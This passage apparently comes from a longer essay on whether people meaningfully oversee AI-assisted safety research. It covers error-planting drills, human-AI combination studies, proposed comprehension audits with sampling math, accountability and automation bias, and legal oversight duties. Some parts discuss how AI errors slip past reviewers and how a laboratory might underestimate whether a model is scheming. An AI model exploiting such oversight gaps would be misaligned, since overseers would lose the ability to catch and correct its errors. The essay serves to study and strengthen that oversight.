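Even a perfect drill would not show how well she catches unfamiliar errors, because her colleague can plant only the kinds of mistake he can think of. Suppose half of the assistant's real errors are of those kinds, and she catches 65% of them but only 10% of the rest. Her true detection rate is then about 38%. Planting a thousand more errors of the familiar kinds would make the 65% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal that her overall rate is lower.

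### Whether the person improves on the AI

A researcher who catches 65% of planted errors may still make the final answers worse, by rejecting good answers or replacing bad ones with worse ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on this, combining the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

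Most of that research predates chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation, not a test of dividing the work.

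AI agents carried out the research for *AutoAnalysis* with little human involvement, finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step and had an AI from a different family of models audit more. They describe their own checks as "a sanity check" and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

Jain and colleagues show that dividing the work between people and AI can improve accuracy. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving people the evidence-only assistant as well raised it to 91.3%.

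This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. The DeepMind researchers could check this because they had the right answers, and a laboratory could do something similar for analysis code. But when choosing an honesty test, the laboratory would have no score showing whether the researcher or her assistant does better alone, so the average loss in these experiments is a weak argument for leaving that choice to the AI.

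### What the habits do for the four answers

The habits protect the researcher's four answers to very different degrees.

| What she asks the AI | Most useful habit | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Which honesty test to use | Write down beforehand what the test must establish | A requirement she doesn't know about |
| Where to set the threshold | Ask for scores on known lies and known honest replies | Lies unlike the ones she tested |
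| To write the analysis code | Work out a small example by hand and compare | Errors that the example doesn't trigger |
| What the results mean | List rival explanations, and what each predicts, before reading the AI's | An explanation that nobody thought of |

Checking is most useful for the analysis code. A researcher could make up three short replies of different lengths, calculate the threshold from the written method, and see whether the code returns the same number. This might take fifteen minutes, and it would probably have exposed the mismatch that Cooney and colleagues found between a detector's description and its code.

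Choosing the test helps a researcher a lot if she already knows what honesty requires, but very little otherwise. A second AI might supply the requirement she is missing, but the errors that Litvak's AI reviewers missed were omissions.

Planting errors helps least with the interpretation, because a colleague can't plant one unless somebody knows the right answer. The colleague could plant errors in the interpretation of an older experiment that later work has explained, which would give some idea of how easily a confident paragraph persuades the researcher. For her own model, a written list of rival explanations will at least show her which ones her experiments haven't ruled out.

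## Testing whether people understand what they approve

A record of approvals shows that someone used her formal authority, but not whether she judged the answers. Suppose one researcher works out examples by hand and lists rival explanations before she approves her AI assistant's answers, and another just approves them. Their records look almost the same, with 40 answers, a few refusals and a signature. Asking them how they checked doesn't settle who judged the answers either, since pilots have sincerely remembered cues that were never there.

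According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality when the reviewer lacks evidence, time or authority. A laboratory can check its records to see whether she had these, but somebody has to ask her about the evidence to find out whether she understood it.

An outside examiner could also give the researcher more reason to check the AI's answers. She has little reason to check them when other people bear most of the loss from her mistakes. If she may have to explain her design to the examiner, she also stands to lose by not understanding it.

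### An oral exam for a piece of research

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues, who also measured the decline in review comments in open-source projects, proposed comprehension audits. Independent auditors would examine the people responsible for a piece of research.

The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months and would need to be as technically qualified as its experts. They would follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and choose contributions to audit. A contribution is a unit of work that somebody is accountable for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. The researcher's honesty design would count, and so would a project on which she ran hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results would be accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

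Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as coming from a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have become sparser. They choose others at random and must hold a meeting about each of those. For the contributions they didn't choose at random, they can decide after reading the records that a meeting is unnecessary and file a short report explaining why.

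The auditors prepare their questions before they tell the team about the meeting, and the team then gets too little notice to make up for work it never understood. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the laboratory has to treat the contribution as though it had failed until the meeting takes place.

The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find a file or display a graph, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. They also have to say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they approved it. At least one contributor must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to know everything.

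Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed, but they need only good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can. Every team would fail a stricter test, because nobody fully understands these systems.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. A failure pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for use inside the company, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and can be forced to withdraw what it has already released. A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force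 during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with invented cases. In one, a team has built a program that trains a model in many ways and automatically hands the best-scoring version to other teams. The team lead describes the program well and says that it leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though someone had reviewed every change to the code.

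A researcher who approved all four of her assistant's answers without examining them would probably fail in the same way, perhaps when an auditor asked how her test establishes what the model believes.

### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a small share of a laboratory's work. Suppose a share *f* of its contributions would fail an audit. A contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

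1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other failure rates.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
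|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large laboratory, but if all 17 pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its contributions would fail. That would rule out a general collapse of understanding, which the audits are mainly meant to catch, but one contribution in ten could still be something nobody there understands.

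The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only 60%, they would need 29 audits instead of 17 in the worst case and 152 instead of 90 in the mildest.

Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, which may not hold if the auditors concentrate on a few teams. Suppose a laboratory has 20 teams, five of which understand none of their work. If the auditors take all 17 contributions from four teams chosen at random, there is a 28% chance that they pick none of those five and find no failures. Spreading the audits across teams avoids this without adding any.

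Auditors can find failures with fewer audits by targeting contributions that show warning signs. If contributions with thin review are twice as likely to fail, auditors at a laboratory with a 5% failure rate need 44 audits of such contributions instead of 90 random ones. Targeted audits don't measure how common failure is across the laboratory, so Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to stay random.

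### Cramming, weak auditors and blame

A team could cram between the notice and the meeting. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer won't cover, and records from the time of the work. Cramming makes the sample misleading, because the audited contribution is then the only one anybody has read. It can still be useful, since a researcher who reads her own code for the first time may find an error in it.

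The auditors could lack the expertise to notice a gap, or depend too much on the laboratory to report it. They need much the same scarce expertise as the people they examine, and may learn about the work from the same kind of AI assistant, so they could pick up the same misreading. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to conduct the meeting from their own understanding, and ask the review board to watch for those who rely on AI too much. Their strongest protection against dependence on the laboratory is a legal requirement for outside audits by auditors it doesn't choose. For now, the few organisations able to do this work mostly depend on laboratories letting them in, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that this puts the organisations' independence in doubt.

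Another worry is that audits would blame individuals for systems they cannot control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the consequences fall on the organisation, an executive has to fix the problem, contributors answer as a group, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. These are good rules, but individuals could still be blamed informally, because everyone will know whose project held up the release.

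Competition could also weaken the audits, since a laboratory that pauses a release loses time to rivals that don't. The reply is that independent auditors and public reporting make it harder to weaken the audits quietly, and that rules that bind all competitors would be the strongest remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

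Nobody has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors would examine about 22 contributions over three months, taking roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the laboratory's. It would measure whether the two auditors grade the same meeting alike at least 90% of the time. It couldn't show that the audits work, because if everyone passed, the staff might understand their contributions very well or the auditors might be unable to tell when they don't. One way to check would be to slip in a few people who had only skimmed a contribution and see whether the auditors failed them.

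### Does having to answer for a decision make people check?

Bodkin and colleagues also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully. They cite *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had students and professional pilots do simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors.

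This is weaker evidence than it looks, since careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. According to a fuller report on the pilots, published in 1998, the experimenters made some of them accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with better checking.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a more encouraging result. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who weren't. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same effect. A laboratory that holds its researchers accountable for how much they produce should therefore not expect this to reduce their automation bias much.

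Comprehension audits hold people accountable for something close to accuracy, but the deterrent could be weak. If auditors examine one contribution in fifty and a researcher who fails loses two working weeks (80 hours), not understanding her design loses her an expected 1.6 hours (80 ÷ 50), even if she is sure to fail when audited. Checking 40 answers properly takes about eight hours. The auditors would have to examine one contribution in ten for her expected loss to equal the time she saves by not checking. The rules that protect her from blame weaken the deterrent further by reducing what she personally stands to lose. She may still dislike looking foolish in front of an expert for 90 minutes, and that could matter more to her than the lost hours.

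### How much understanding is enough

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the minimum a person must understand for her oversight to be meaningful, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can test an answer instead of judging whether it sounds right, can rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and can recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another.

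A programmer can meet the threshold without being able to do the work by hand. She can forget a language's syntax as long as she knows what must always be true of the program and how it could fail. This is close to the requirement for effective design authority, but she must also be able to cope without the AI when something goes wrong.

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly when understanding falls below a threshold. During routine work, the AI makes up for what the person no longer knows, so nobody notices the gap until something unusual happens. Lin and colleagues don't show that the threshold exists or measure where it lies, and the collapse may often be a gradual decline that people discover late. But it could be sudden in at least one way. In Lijo's example, a researcher who gets slower at finding errors eventually has no reason to check at all. That point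 depends on the assistant's error rate as well as her knowledge, so a laboratory couldn't set one permanent threshold.

Lin and colleagues would test people regularly without AI, for instance by having a programmer diagnose a planted bug. These tests show whether a particular person is fit to approve work at all, whereas a comprehension audit checks whether a team understood one finished piece of work. Lin and colleagues want each person to pass the tests before taking on the responsibility. If someone can't, the institution should redesign the tool, narrow that person's role or give the job to someone who can do it, rather than leave the person in place as "an assignable point of blame".

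They also expect the tests to become box-ticking wherever an organisation rewards speed, because people will then do the minimum needed to pass. They recommend giving staff credit for the time they spend checking, which few organisations now do.

### Mathematicians on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already started to test understanding on a large scale by requiring authors to submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. STOC introduced the requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers feared talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

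According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper's video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author presenting. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. If no video arrives, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

Making a video is a much easier test than a comprehension audit. Authors had two weeks after the paper deadline to prepare, chose what to talk about, and faced no follow-up questions. An author could learn a good explanation from the AI that wrote the proof, and the team lead in the invented case of the unfinished runs would have made an excellent video.

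The video takes little enough effort that everyone can be asked for one. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Oral exams with prepared questions would take far longer. Organisations whose output AI has multiplied have the greatest need to test understanding, but they will also find it hardest to test more than a sample.

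A bad video also matters less in mathematics, because reviewers can check the proof whether or not its author understands it. The organisers describe the rules as experiments and won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos revealed anything.

### A law that mentions automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much.

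Vicente and Matute's first experiment showed that awareness is a weak defence. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that it is vague about how much those people must understand. It comes closest to a real check for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

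The requirement is also not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products must comply by August 2028. The duties have not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and complains that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

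Even once Article 14 applies, it will do little for alignment research, because that isn't one of the eight areas. A laboratory that uses an AI to design its honesty tests won't have to show that anybody there understood the AI's answers.

### When a rule about oversight makes things worse

Ben Green thinks rules like this can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green found evidence suggesting that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Green also found that promising human oversight makes it easier to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because everyone assumes a person will catch the mistakes. If something goes wrong, the official at the end of the process takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

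Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency says they will. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reach a similar view about AI agents. A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving its actions, judging their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences. Having her in the loop helps only if she can check what the agent did without relying on the agent's own summary.

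Comprehension audits partly meet Green's demand, since they produce evidence about whether people understand what they approve. But they could also become another source of unwarranted reassurance. A company could report in its safety argument that every team had passed its audit, and readers might take this to mean that the teams' work was sound.

People can pass the test even when they have judged their work badly. In one case invented by Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer runs a set of benchmarks, gets a strange result on one, reruns them all with different settings, and reports only the second run. She can list three possible causes and explain why she chose not to investigate, but she can't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because she understands what she did. Bodkin and colleagues designed the test this way so that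 a failure always means a loss of understanding and people have no reason to hide their mistakes. That seems sensible, provided that nobody later presents the pass as evidence that the benchmark results are right.

### Control as more than understanding

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a more demanding standard, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote it partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans must keep meaningful control but few could say what that was.

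The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. This means its behaviour would be different if those reasons or facts were different. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

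Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on approves everything, but the outcome doesn't depend on her reasons. An automated system that people have designed well could meet both conditions with nobody watching.

A comprehension audit mostly tests tracing, because it looks for somebody who understands the work and answers for it. A team could pass and still not meet the tracking condition. Suppose the researcher understands her honesty test but objects that it measures the wrong thing, and her laboratory releases the model anyway because the schedule is fixed. She would do well in the oral exam, but the design doesn't follow her judgment.

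A test of tracking has to show what happens when a person objects. Auditors could count how many past objections changed a design. They could also plant an error and see whether anyone acts after the reviewer notices it, which the experts in *EduPanel* often failed to do.

### Understanding every part and misjudging the whole

Regulators test the operators of nuclear plants, and the examiners know the right answers because engineers understand how a reactor works. An auditor can likewise know what a piece of analysis code does, and so can test whether the team understands it. But whether a model is safe to release is a hard-to-supervise question, and the auditor doesn't know the right answer any more than the team does.

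The required depth of understanding divides the same way. An audit would require the researcher to thoroughly understand three of the four things she asked her AI about, which are the choice of test, the threshold and the code. She needs only familiarity with what the results mean, and an error of scientific judgment doesn't count against her. Auditors could hardly ask for more, since they can't mark her down for a wrong interpretation that nobody can show to be wrong, but this means that the answer that most needs judgment is checked least.

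Auditing contributions one at a time also misses the connections between them. In the example of ten studies that share an assumption, every team could pass by explaining its own study perfectly, yet the laboratory could still badly underestimate the chance that the model is scheming.

The auditors could treat the overall safety assessment as a contribution of its own, and ask the team that wrote it which single mistake would undo most of its evidence. If the team can't name one, it probably hasn't looked. Once it names a mistake, the auditors can ask what it did to rule that mistake out, but they can't ask about one that neither they nor the team has thought of.
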